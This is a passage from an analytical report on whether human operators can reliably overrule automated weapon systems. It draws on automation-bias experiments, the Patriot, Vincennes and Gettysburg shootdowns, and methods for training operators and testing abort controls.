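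Greater reliability can also make failures harder to notice. David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reported in a 2016 review, which Kahn and colleagues cite, that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Improving the software may still reduce the total number of wrong attacks, because there are fewer mistakes to miss. For example, if an operator catches half of 10 mistakes, five get through. If better software makes only two mistakes, at most two get through, even if the operator misses both. The air force is safer with the better software, but it would be wrong to count the operator as a second safeguard.

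Jamieson and Skraaning, whose experiments in nuclear control rooms gave mixed results on transparency, doubt that findings like those of Onnasch and colleagues can predict performance in complex workplaces. Their doubt is reasonable, because a laboratory task usually has one automated function and one clear failure, while a fighter pilot deals with several systems, a crew and an enemy. The combined result is a good reason to test operators during failures, but it doesn't provide an error rate an air force can use in planning.

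### Nine thousand people identifying aircraft

Most of these experiments were small, but Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile. They completed five practice rounds and then ten timed ones. In most of the timed rounds, after participants answered, an AI or a human analyst offered an identification that was randomly right or wrong, and participants could change their answer.

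Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. They did so more often in the harder rounds and when they had heard that the adviser had been tested extensively. Those who had done well during practice changed their answers less often.

People least familiar with AI had a 19% chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 29% for those with middling familiarity and 22% for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI, while greater knowledge teaches them its limits. If so, operators might be most at risk of trusting AI too much shortly after an introductory course. But background in AI explained very little of the differences between people, so an air force couldn't use it to pick reliable supervisors.

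A changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who corrects a wrong identification after good advice has used the AI well, but the main measure counts that the same as abandoning a correct identification after bad advice. The curve therefore shows who was more willing to follow the AI, which isn't a direct measure of bias.

Horowitz and Kahn defended using the public by arguing that low-ranking personnel would do this kind of identification and that there was no reason to expect them to differ from other people. The later West Point results weaken that argument. The cadets got 77% right, while the public averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice. That is barely better than guessing between two options, so the public had little basis for resisting advice.

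### Simulated decisions to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reported much heavier reliance. Participants saw eight aerial images in about five seconds, each with a symbol marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile.

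The robot's responses were random, but participants didn't know that. When the robot disagreed with them, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases in the first experiment (135 undergraduates) and 67.3% in the second (423 American adults online). The decision whether to fire also went against the participant's first identification in 61.9% and 66.7% of the cases where the robot disagreed, respectively.

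The students' first identifications were right 72.1% of the time, but their accuracy fell to 53.8% when the robot disagreed. The online participants' accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than guessing.

Some of this deference was reasonable. Participants were only moderately sure of their first answers, at about 55 out of 100, and those who changed their minds had been less sure than those who didn't. They also never learned whether an earlier answer had been right, so they couldn't discover that the robot was useless. But the online participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, although they had never seen evidence that it could do the task.

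The robot's appearance mattered little. Online participants reversed their identifications in 67.9% of disagreements with a humanlike robot and 65.1% of those with a plain machine that answered in a text box. An air force therefore can't stop operators from deferring to the software just by making its interface less friendly.

Participants were somewhat more reluctant to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian". This suggests that people may resist bad advice to kill more than bad advice to hold fire. But it was only a tendency, and the participants knew that nobody would die. In a real fight, fear of an approaching aircraft could have the opposite effect on a crew.

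Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their memory game doesn't resemble military targeting and call for studies with military and police personnel. The game also removed the evidence before the robot disagreed, so participants couldn't recheck it. A supervisor who can still see the radar track and the transponder code should do better than the participants did, but one who has only a disappearing picture and a recommendation might not.

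### Would trained crews do better?

The West Point results are somewhat encouraging. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the cadets the same aircraft-identification test that Horowitz and Kahn had given the public in 2022. They looked for automation bias in the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's answer against a guide to the aircraft's wings and tail. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public.

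Those percentages understate the risk, because the advice was correct in about half of the trials, where the error could not occur. When the advice was wrong, the estimated error rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI. The cadets' better practice scores therefore don't fully account for their lower error rate.

The study can't show that military training caused the difference between the two groups. West Point selects its students, and many people became more familiar with AI in the three years between the two groups' tests. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and those who did earned a small amount of course credit. The cadets were also still in training, and they did a single task at a computer rather than while flying a fighter. They hadn't spent months watching software that was almost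 always right.

The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues consider this confidence well founded, and it would be sensible in service. In the experiment, however, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. An operator who relies on a certificate of testing could still follow mistaken advice in conditions that the tests didn't cover.

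The experiment measured only commission errors. Participants always gave an answer before the AI did, so nobody could miss a threat because the software had failed to report it. Forming their own judgment first probably also helped them, but a supervisor of an uncrewed fighter will often see the software's label before forming one.

Evidence from experienced professionals is less comforting. In Olson and Sarter's study, Boeing 757 pilots often approved actions containing a conflict they hadn't noticed, and imperfect automation made air traffic controllers worse at their job. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, also concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. Training probably makes the very high error rates in Holbrook's experiments unlikely when the evidence is on the screen. It is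 much less clear that training helps an operator notice something the software didn't report.

### Rejecting good advice

Underuse gets less attention than overuse, perhaps because people tend to blame harmful action more than harmful inaction. But a crew that ignores the software when it is right may be killed by a missile it was warned about, or may shoot down an airliner full of passengers that the software had labeled civilian.

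Kahn and colleagues report that participants rejected correct AI advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of their trials, and members of the public did so in 45.1% of theirs. They conclude that whatever protected the cadets from overusing the AI had not made them more willing to accept good advice.

These figures are probably too high. The paper describes an analysis of trials in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in about 44% of rounds, would give about 519 trials with any advice at all, and the analysis includes 516. It therefore seems to count cadets who were already right, received advice that agreed with them and had nothing to change.

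The cadets were better at the task, so more of their "rejections" would be empty in this way, and they may have used good advice better than the public did. The same counting would make the rates for wrong advice too low, since some participants had already made the same mistake as the AI. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer.

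Other evidence suggests underuse is real, though nobody knows how common it is among weapon crews. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, the people least familiar with AI were among the least willing to change their answers. The air traffic controllers who worked with imperfect automation felt more confident about working without it than those who had reliable automation. That may be a reasonable response to poor automation, but if an upgrade fixed it and the controllers still ignored it, that would be disuse.

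Making operators generally more suspicious would therefore lead them to accept less bad advice but reject more good advice. An air force needs operators who can tell the two apart, and it has to measure both kinds of mistake to know whether they can.

### Why crews may learn to distrust their own vetoes

An operator can be fairly good at noticing when the software is wrong and still look bad. In an invented example, the software recommends 200 attacks, of which four are wrong. The operator catches half of the wrong ones and rejects 5% of the 196 sound ones, resulting in two justified vetoes and about 10 unjustified ones.

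If the crew later finds out what each target was, it will learn that about five in six of its vetoes were mistakes. It may reasonably conclude that the software is usually right when they disagree, and start to veto less. The table shows what happens if the crew becomes half as likely to veto any given recommendation, or stops vetoing altogether.

| Crew's behaviour | Wrong attacks prevented | Wrong attacks approved | Sound attacks vetoed | Total mistakes by the crew |
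|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Half as likely to veto | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Never vetoes | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The crew makes the fewest mistakes if it never vetoes, but it then also approves the most wrong attacks. An air force that scored operators on their percentage of correct decisions would give the original crew 94% and the crew that approved everything 98%, so it would be rewarding operators for no longer trying to stop wrong attacks.

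The score is misleading because it treats losing a correct attack and attacking the wrong aircraft as equally bad. As with mistaken aborts, losing about five correct attacks to prevent one wrong attack is usually worthwhile if the target could be an airliner, but may not be if it could be a missile heading for a ship.

The crew's vetoes are also more informative than their record suggests. Only 2% of all recommendations are wrong, but about 17% of the vetoed ones are. The vetoes therefore identify a small group of targets that are eight times as likely as average to be mistakes, so they are worth checking again. Crews won't learn this if they hear only that most of their vetoes were wrong.

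Better software makes the crew's record look even worse. If only one recommendation in 200 is wrong and the operator is as careful as before, 400 recommendations will produce one justified veto and about 20 unjustified ones. At 20 recommendations a day, the crew would average one justified veto every 20 days and about one unjustified veto a day.

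## What happened when crews had to overrule a weapon system?

Crews with the power to hold fire have shot down friendly and civilian aircraft, and military investigators have published some of what went wrong. The best-documented cases are two shootdowns by US Army Patriot batteries in the 2003 Iraq war and those by the cruisers USS Vincennes in 1988 and USS Gettysburg in December 2024. The software misidentified the target in both Patriot shootdowns, but the Vincennes crew misread correct data.

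### A Tornado that looked like a missile

Patriot is a ground-based system that fires interceptors at aircraft and ballistic missiles. On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a British Tornado began descending towards its base in Kuwait. The software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed the crew a symbol for one heading straight at them. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they did, killing both airmen aboard the Tornado.

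The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered missiles from all over the world, which made them broad enough to fit a Tornado coming in to land. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have reflected what Iraq actually had.

The software also factored in the Tornado's failure to reply to identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio signal that asks an aircraft to identify itself. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a failed power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning. The missile battery also hadn't loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.

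The crew could have overridden the classification just by waiting. The board found that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, and the army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised on generic threats more than on false alarms. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so it reached its headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and had only a narrow view of the airspace.

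US Central Command also investigated. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that it blamed the Tornado's transponder and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but found that the rules weren't robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft.

It is less clear which mode the crew was using. Patriot needs the operators' consent to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode they can only veto a shot before launch. The British summary describes the crew launching the missile, which suggests that they gave consent. Other accounts emphasize automatic operation, and Cummings, Bruni and colleagues report that Patriot operators had only about 15 seconds to veto a shot. The one-minute and 15-second figures may measure different things, but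 a crew with a minute had a much better chance to question the symbol.

### An order to get ready that fired a missile

The second shootdown followed from an attempt to prevent another mistake. The fullest account is in *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and later studied the shootdowns for the army.

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. Batteries left the software in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so the system couldn't fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. When electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."

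He meant his order to prepare for an attack, but the software already had a target and could fire without further permission, so the first available launcher fired. This was a mode error, because the same order would have been harmless in semi-automatic mode. The interceptor switched on its seeker near the predicted meeting point, where there was no ballistic missile. It detected a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed the pilot.

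The standby setting was a poor substitute for consent because the command that prepared the launcher also removed the last barrier to firing. Separate commands for these steps would have given the commanders the chance they wanted to check again before firing.

Patriot operators can also abort an interceptor in flight. An army board decided that there had been enough evidence to abort and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and doubts that the crew ever knew they had fired at an F/A-18. He has the better argument about blame, because the director had to realise first that his order had launched a missile and then that the track was false, all within an abort window whose length nobody has published. If the board was right about the evidence, though, designers should ask why it wasn't obvious to the crew.

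### Thousands of friendly flights for each enemy missile

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance across the whole war. Its full report is classified, but the public summary is favourable about missile defence. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. Eight engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did.

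Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over the same period, so the two shootdowns amount to roughly one for every 20,000 friendly flights, a low rate. But they were also two of Patriot's 11 engagements, which is the more useful figure for judging how carefully a crew should examine a proposed shot.

The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy missiles at about 4,000 to one. With so many friendly aircraft, a missing IFF reply is weak evidence of an enemy. If IFF failed on 1% of friendly flights, 40 friendly aircraft would fail to reply for every enemy missile. This is a rough illustration, because one battery doesn't see every flight and the software also considers a target's movement. But the Tornado's movement fitted the criteria too.

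IFF had performed poorly in many exercises before the war, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had managed to fix it. The board also found that Patriot, surveillance aircraft and warships shared much less information than people assumed, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training.

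### Hawley's case against undue trust

Hawley traces the problem to the origins of Patriot's automatic mode. Engineers adapted its logic from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among airliners and friendly jets, where a track is much easier to misclassify. When the army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it advised crews not to use automatic mode.

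Crews used the Patriot system against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley argues that the army was too pleased with the results. It then put less experienced people in the crews, gave them less training, and taught them to trust the system without question.

Hawley had warned against this in an unpublished paper in 1992. After the shootdowns, one of the army's investigators told him that the paper had predicted everything. Hawley has a stake in this account because it vindicates him, but he wrote the warning 11 years before the shootdowns, and the Defense Science Board also criticised how crews had learned to trust the software.

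He is more pessimistic than the board. He argues that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever controls the crew has. He is no longer sure what adequate training would be, because people are poor at watching a reliable system for hours and then stepping in at the right moment. Giving such a crew more controls might not improve its judgment much.

The army changed its training afterwards. Crews now learn that the system can be wrong and how to query its classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

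He considers automatic mode necessary against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, but he objects that Patriot's version is mostly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement without taking over the whole job.

### An airliner that was climbing

The case of the USS Vincennes is the hardest to reconcile with the belief that a person will correct a machine. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both civilian and military aircraft. The ship's Aegis system, which combines radar, computers and weapons control, tracked the airliner. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

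Aegis had the right information about the airliner. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, the plane was climbing slowly in a civilian air corridor, but the crew misinterpreted the data on its altitude, speed and bearing and concluded that it was descending towards them at a fighter's speed. The captain, Will Rogers, judged it a threat and ordered two missiles fired, so this wasn't a case of software firing because nobody objected.

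The crew had little time to find the mistake. The investigators put the airliner's speed at 400 to 475 miles per hour, and when the missiles destroyed it, it was nine miles from the ship, or little more than a minute away. Overriding the software wouldn't have helped, because the mistake hadn't come from the software. Someone had to reread the altitude, notice that it was rising and persuade the captain not to fire.

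The display may have made that harder. An operator who sees only an altitude has to compare at least two readings to tell whether an aircraft is climbing, and may misremember the first under stress. Defence Secretary Frank Carlucci announced that the navy would modify the devices that displayed critical information about approaching targets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. He also said Aegis operators would undergo psychological testing. These remedies suggest officials blamed both the equipment and its operators.

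The crew's mistaken beliefs about the aircraft also persisted after the engagement. Admiral William Crowe, the country's most senior military officer, first said that the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its normal corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that the investigation led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty contradicted him on all three points. Commanders ashore repeated the mistake even after the shooting had stopped, so it isn't surprising that nobody on the ship corrected it in time.

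Crowe later said that the captain "never received the clear evidence" he thought he needed that the aircraft was not hostile. Under that standard, the airliner counted as hostile until proven otherwise. A captain defending his ship might reasonably apply it to a diving fighter, but this crew already had evidence against an attack and had misread it.

### Two missiles in about a minute

The cruiser Gettysburg also uses Aegis, in a version more than three decades newer. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, it was defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea against drones and missiles from Yemen's Houthi forces. Several F/A-18 Super Hornets were returning to the carrier when the cruiser's crew mistook one for an anti-ship cruise missile and shot it down. About a minute later, the crew fired at a second jet. Both people in the first jet ejected and survived.

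The crew lacked the information that should have identified the jets. Their IFF had failed intermittently for weeks, and Link 16, the radio network that shares aircraft positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The people on watch didn't know IFF wasn't working, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the surveillance aircraft overhead had radar trouble too.

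Both jets were therefore labeled "unknown" instead of "friendly". Some people on the Gettysburg believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The missing signals fitted that belief, so the crew had less reason to suspect their equipment. The published accounts don't specify which mode Aegis was in, but the investigators treated the shots as the captain's decision.

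They called that decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" (Breaking Defense, 2025) and judged it wrong given all the information available to him. They also criticised people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs, failing to speak up and relying too heavily on the ship's technology. The captain left his post about a month later. Whether the navy removed him because of the shootdown is unclear from the redacted report (The Washington Times, 2025).

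The captain had also missed some chances to understand the situation before that night. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group and hadn't taken part in planning the evening's strikes on Yemen. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists the lack of joint training among the causes, along with a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that the captain's team didn't challenge him strongly enough.

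### Did anybody stop the second missile?

At 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, the minute the firing began, the strike group's lawyer saw friendly tracks where the supposed cruise missile had been. Someone then said "Stop shooting at us" over the radio.

The investigators found that the battle watch captain, the officer in a position to intervene, didn't cancel an engagement or order a ceasefire for almost five minutes, according to Air Force Times. By then both missiles had finished their flights. The War Zone adds that people ignored or didn't hear calls to cease fire. The group had the evidence and authority to stop the engagement, but no order reached the cruiser in time.

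The second missile missed anyway. The jet's crew saw it turn towards them, switched on their afterburners and prepared to eject. The missile's motor burned out, and it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them before hitting the sea. The burnout alone doesn't explain the miss, since a missile can keep coasting towards its target after its fuel is gone.

Two days after the incident, Fox News reported that the navy was looking into whether the Gettysburg had switched off the missile's guidance, which would have been a late and crude abort. The Washington Times later wrote that the missile "deactivated before impact", without explaining who or what had deactivated it. The published findings don't establish whether the jet's speed and manoeuvres alone saved its crew or someone on the ship helped, so the present evidence doesn't justify counting this as a successful override.

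The ship also targeted a third Super Hornet but didn't fire at it. The public accounts give no reason.

### Where the chances to stop were lost

| | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18, 2003 | Airliner, 1988 | F/A-18, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the system reported | An anti-radiation missile | A ballistic missile that didn't exist | A climbing aircraft | An unknown aircraft |
| What led to the shot | The crew launched | An order to get ready, in automatic mode | The captain's order | The captain's decision |
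| What people didn't know | The Tornado's IFF had failed | The order would fire a missile | The aircraft was climbing | The ship's IFF had failed |
| What might have stopped it | Waiting for the track to change | Keeping launchers on standby, or an abort in flight | Rereading the altitude | Checking with the carrier |

A better classifier would have helped most with the two Patriot shots, and a better altitude display with the Vincennes. The 2003 F/A-18 shootdown is the only clear failure of mode and procedure. On the Gettysburg, the most useful addition to the display might have been a warning that IFF was unreliable, so that the crew didn't treat the lack of a reply as evidence.

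Training contributed because Patriot crews had learned to trust their software too much and the Gettysburg's crew had too little practice with the aircraft around them. Pressure is harder to separate from the other causes. All the crews believed that they or the people they protected were under attack, and holding fire can feel reckless in that situation.

### Should people have more authority, or less?

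More human authority would probably have saved the F/A-18 in 2003. If the software had required consent to fire after the launchers became ready, the tactical director could have prepared them without firing. Of these cases, this one best supports the Defense Science Board's recommendation.

It would have helped the Tornado much less if the British account is right that the crew launched the missile themselves, because they could already have refused to fire. They needed better evidence, or a rule that required them to ask somebody with a wider view. The captains of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg also had the authority to hold fire, but decided to shoot.

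The argument for giving humans less authority is strongest for the Vincennes. Software could have refused to fire at an aircraft climbing in a civilian corridor, although an enemy who learned of the rule could exploit it. Taking the decision away from the crew that shot down the Tornado would only have removed their chance to wait, and automatic mode had already fired on a target that didn't exist. On the Gettysburg, software acting alone would have had the same faulty IFF.

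A more useful rule would require the person and the software to agree before either could fire. That would probably have saved the 2003 F/A-18 and might have saved the airliner. It wouldn't have helped the Tornado, because the crew and software agreed on the wrong answer, and it might not have helped the Gettysburg's first target. Protecting those two aircraft required a separate check, such as one by Patriot's battalion headquarters or the carrier that was expecting its own jets.

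After the second Patriot shootdown, the US Air Force barred batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get approval, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of use. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that needed intercepting. The rule makes more sense for aircraft, which usually give crews more time and are more likely to be friendly.

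Operators can also abort an engagement by mistake. In a US missile-defence test in June 2017, a sailor mistakenly marked the target as friendly, which caused the interceptor to destroy itself. CSIS's *Sailor Error Responsible for Failed Intercept Test* (2017) reports that the Missile Defense Agency had ruled out the interceptor and Aegis as the cause. The override worked as designed, but in a real attack it would have let a ballistic missile through.

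*Machine Failing* (2024) instead traces both the Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns to the way the military buys and develops software. Hawley makes a similar complaint. The Pentagon usually fixes a system's requirements early and tests it with crews late, when there is little time or money left to change the design.

The Gettysburg incident supports this argument. Navy officials said that the software problem affecting the ship's IFF wasn't confined to cruisers, and that they had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the incident. A crew can't allow for a fault that nobody has told them about. But better software wouldn't have made the officers in the strike group order a ceasefire sooner.

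### How far the cases apply to uncrewed fighters

The crews of all these weapons were defending themselves, a ship or troops on the ground. If they had held fire against a real threat, people might have died, whereas holding fire with an uncrewed fighter will often risk only the drone. But the Patriot and Aegis crews monitored the air picture as a team, while a fighter pilot directing drones may be alone.

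The cases also come from a biased sample. A shootdown leads to an investigation, but a crew that correctly ignores a false alarm may leave no public record. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with Patriot's automatic mode in 1991, and nobody has published how many times crews in 2003 held fire on a friendly aircraft that the software had classified as a missile. These investigations can show how overrides fail but not how often. Somebody may have recognised the Gettysburg's third target, a jet, and stopped the shot. If so, the navy's published findings leave out the part that other crews could most usefully copy.

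## Can training and testing show that an override will work?

Before a weapon enters service, an air force needs to know whether its crews can stop a wrong attack. Accident investigations explain how overrides have failed, but only after the fact. Training can improve crews' chances of stopping a wrong attack and testing can measure those chances, but the experiments on training are small, and a convincing test of an abort control needs hundreds or thousands of trials.

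### Practising with software that fails

Trainees who have only seen the software succeed have little reason to look for mistakes. Instructors can plant failures in a simulator, and Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested whether this helps. Their 24 participants ran a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants saw the aid miss faults, while the researchers only warned the others that it might fail.

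Participants who had experienced the misses became less complacent about the alarms and made fewer omission errors. But the training had no apparent effect on how carefully they checked the aid's diagnoses, or on commission errors. The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a modest benefit. Still, it suggests that pilots who train with missing alerts might get better at spotting a threat the software overlooked, yet still approve an attack on an airliner it mislabelled. Instructors should therefore include wrong labels in training as well, and check separately whether pilots get better at catching them.

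Too many planted failures could also make pilots reject correct recommendations. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed, and found that failures affected people more strongly than good experiences did. A final assessment should therefore include plenty of correct recommendations.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concludes that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, which affects experts and teams as well as beginners. It also finds that practice alone doesn't overcome complacency, which arises when several tasks compete for a person's attention, as they do for a pilot directing drones from a fighter. Training may still reduce some errors, as it did in the 2008 experiment, but an air force shouldn't treat a completed course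 as evidence that the errors have stopped.

### Answering before the software does

Another remedy changes the decision procedure. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its advice and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think. They either answered first and could revise their answer after seeing the advice, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or saw it only if they asked.

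The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient in the questions where the AI was wrong.

| What participants saw | Picked the right ingredient | Followed the AI's wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 49% | Not applicable |
| Advice immediately | 8% | 64% |
| One of the three designs | 27% | 48% |

The three designs helped, but people with no AI still did much better on these questions. Across all questions, including those where the AI was right, participants using the designs picked the right ingredient 57% of the time, compared with 56% for those who saw the advice immediately. A rough estimate from these figures is that the designs lowered accuracy by about five percentage points when the advice was good. An air force might accept such a trade for attacks on aircraft that could be airliners, but not for defence against incoming missiles.

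The researchers found no significant differences between answering first, waiting for the advice and asking for it, and they combined the three designs in their main comparison. Participants rated the three designs as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64. Across the experiment, participants who trusted or liked a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. The designs also helped people who enjoy demanding thinking more than those who don't. Pilots might therefore resist a procedure that makes them safer, and some would benefit less than others.

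The procedure also takes time, and a 30-second wait would use up most of the 35 seconds that a supervisor had to decide in the earlier examples. Asking for the pilot's judgment during identification, before the software proposes an attack, would be better. The display could briefly hide the software's label and ask the pilot to identify the track from the radar, transponder and flight plan. Doing this for every aircraft in a busy sky would be impractical, so the software might ask only about tracks that it is likely to propose as targets, although the request would then hint at the hidden label.

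### Trust earned in flight

Pilots also learn from using a system. The US Air Force has studied this with the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which pulls the aircraft up automatically but can be overridden by the pilot. Pilots would soon distrust a system that pulled up during ordinary low flying, so its designers had to limit needless interventions. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2016), by Joseph Lyons and colleagues, examines what test pilots' trust in the system depended on and covers this limit, called the "nuisance budget".

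Niedober, Cacanindin and colleagues (2014) looked at the system's development from the engineers' side. They credited its success to innovative solutions and close agreement between the engineers and the test pilots, and suggested that the way the team designed and tested the system had helped pilots trust it about as much as it deserved. However, test pilots are trained to look for faults, so their trust may develop differently from an ordinary squadron pilot's. The Air Force planned to follow operational pilots for four years, beginning with a visit to Hill Air Force Base, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*.

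This experience is encouraging but only partly relevant to weapons. Auto-GCAS does one narrow job, and no adversary is trying to deceive it. After it pulls up, the pilot can usually see whether the aircraft was about to crash. A supervisor who approves an attack may not find out for days whether the target was hostile, and so has much less chance to learn how far to trust the software.

Trust also changes as people use a system. Wang and six co-authors (2025) reviewed more than 200 hours of test flights from 2021 to 2023 with an optionally piloted aircraft, which can fly with or without a pilot on board. They related changes in the crews' trust and behaviour to changes in the underlying conditions. An air force that measures trust once, at the end of a course, could therefore be misled. The review covered trends during normal autonomous flight, though, and a supervisor's trust matters most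 when something goes wrong.

### Measuring trust in a dogfight

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which produced the X-62A dogfights, tried to measure pilots' trust during combat manoeuvres. Slides by Taylor describe a pilot who does other tasks while software flies the dogfight but can take over at any time. The programme would gauge the pilot's trust in the software from heart rate, skin response, eye tracking and behaviour, such as taking control or attending to the other tasks. A separate assessment would estimate how far the software deserved that trust, based on its past performance in similar situations.

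Comparing those two measurements could reveal misplaced trust, but the individual signals are hard to interpret. A pilot's heart rate may rise because of the fight itself. A pilot can also look at a reading and still misunderstand it, as the Vincennes crew did with the airliner's altitude.

In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) report an experiment that the programme partly funded. Participants did combat-related tasks during live flights while simulated software agents appeared to control the aircraft. The researchers recorded where participants looked and measured their workload, performance and trust. Participants performed better, reported more trust and had a lower workload when a system guided their attention.

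Guiding a pilot's attention could help when the pilot has to watch both the sky and a drone. But Air Combat Evolution aims to increase human trust in autonomous aircraft (Breaking Defense, 2024), and a programme with that aim could count misplaced trust as a success. A better measure for an override is whether pilots rely on the aircraft as much as its performance warrants.

### Testing the abort mechanism

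Testing has to show that the abort works when somebody uses it, and that real operators use it when the software is wrong. Engineers can test most of the first part on the ground by connecting the aircraft's actual computers to a simulator. They send aborts at chosen moments while delaying messages, overloading the computers or disabling parts of the system.

If engineers choose to test an override at five moments in the attack, with four radio link conditions, six possible faults and three levels of computer load, they have 360 combinations to test. Running each one 300 times would take 108,000 trials, or 75 days of continuous testing on one rig if each trial lasted a minute. An air force could do that on the ground but never in flight. Flight tests would instead check that the rig reproduces the real aircraft's behavior, including problems such as a wing blocking the antenna during a turn.

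The engineers also have to decide what counts as success. The attack must end within the promised time, the old authorisation must no longer be valid, and the aircraft must reach its safe state. If the abort worked but the display didn't confirm it, they should record a separate failure.

### Testing the people who use it

A team can test operators by planting errors in simulated missions, a method researchers call seeding. The software is usually right, but on chosen occasions it mislabels an airliner or uses an old track. The testers know the correct answer, so they can count how many wrong attacks the operators stop.

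PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes a simulator study in which each pilot watched four combat drones in each of six scenarios, reported unusual behaviour and chose one drone to attack a ground target. In four of the scenarios, one drone was unreliable, so four of the 24 drones each pilot watched, or one in six, made errors. Pilots who see faults that often are likely to stay more alert than they would after months of reliable service.

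More realistic error rates make the test much longer. If one attack proposal in 50 is wrong and each pilot sees 20 a day, 30 pilots need five days to encounter 60 errors in total. Testers could shorten this by planting more errors, but they should also give some pilots a long run of correct proposals before a single wrong one. The first error is especially informative because it shows how pilots behave before they have a reason to be suspicious.

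The participants should be representative of the people who will use the weapon, and should have the same interface and workload. A test pilot who supervises one drone from a quiet room may do far better than a squadron pilot who directs three while flying a fighter. The missions should also include valid attacks that look odd. Otherwise an operator who aborted everything would get a perfect score, and nobody would measure the false aborts that might lead crews to switch the control off.

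### Why the slowest aborts matter

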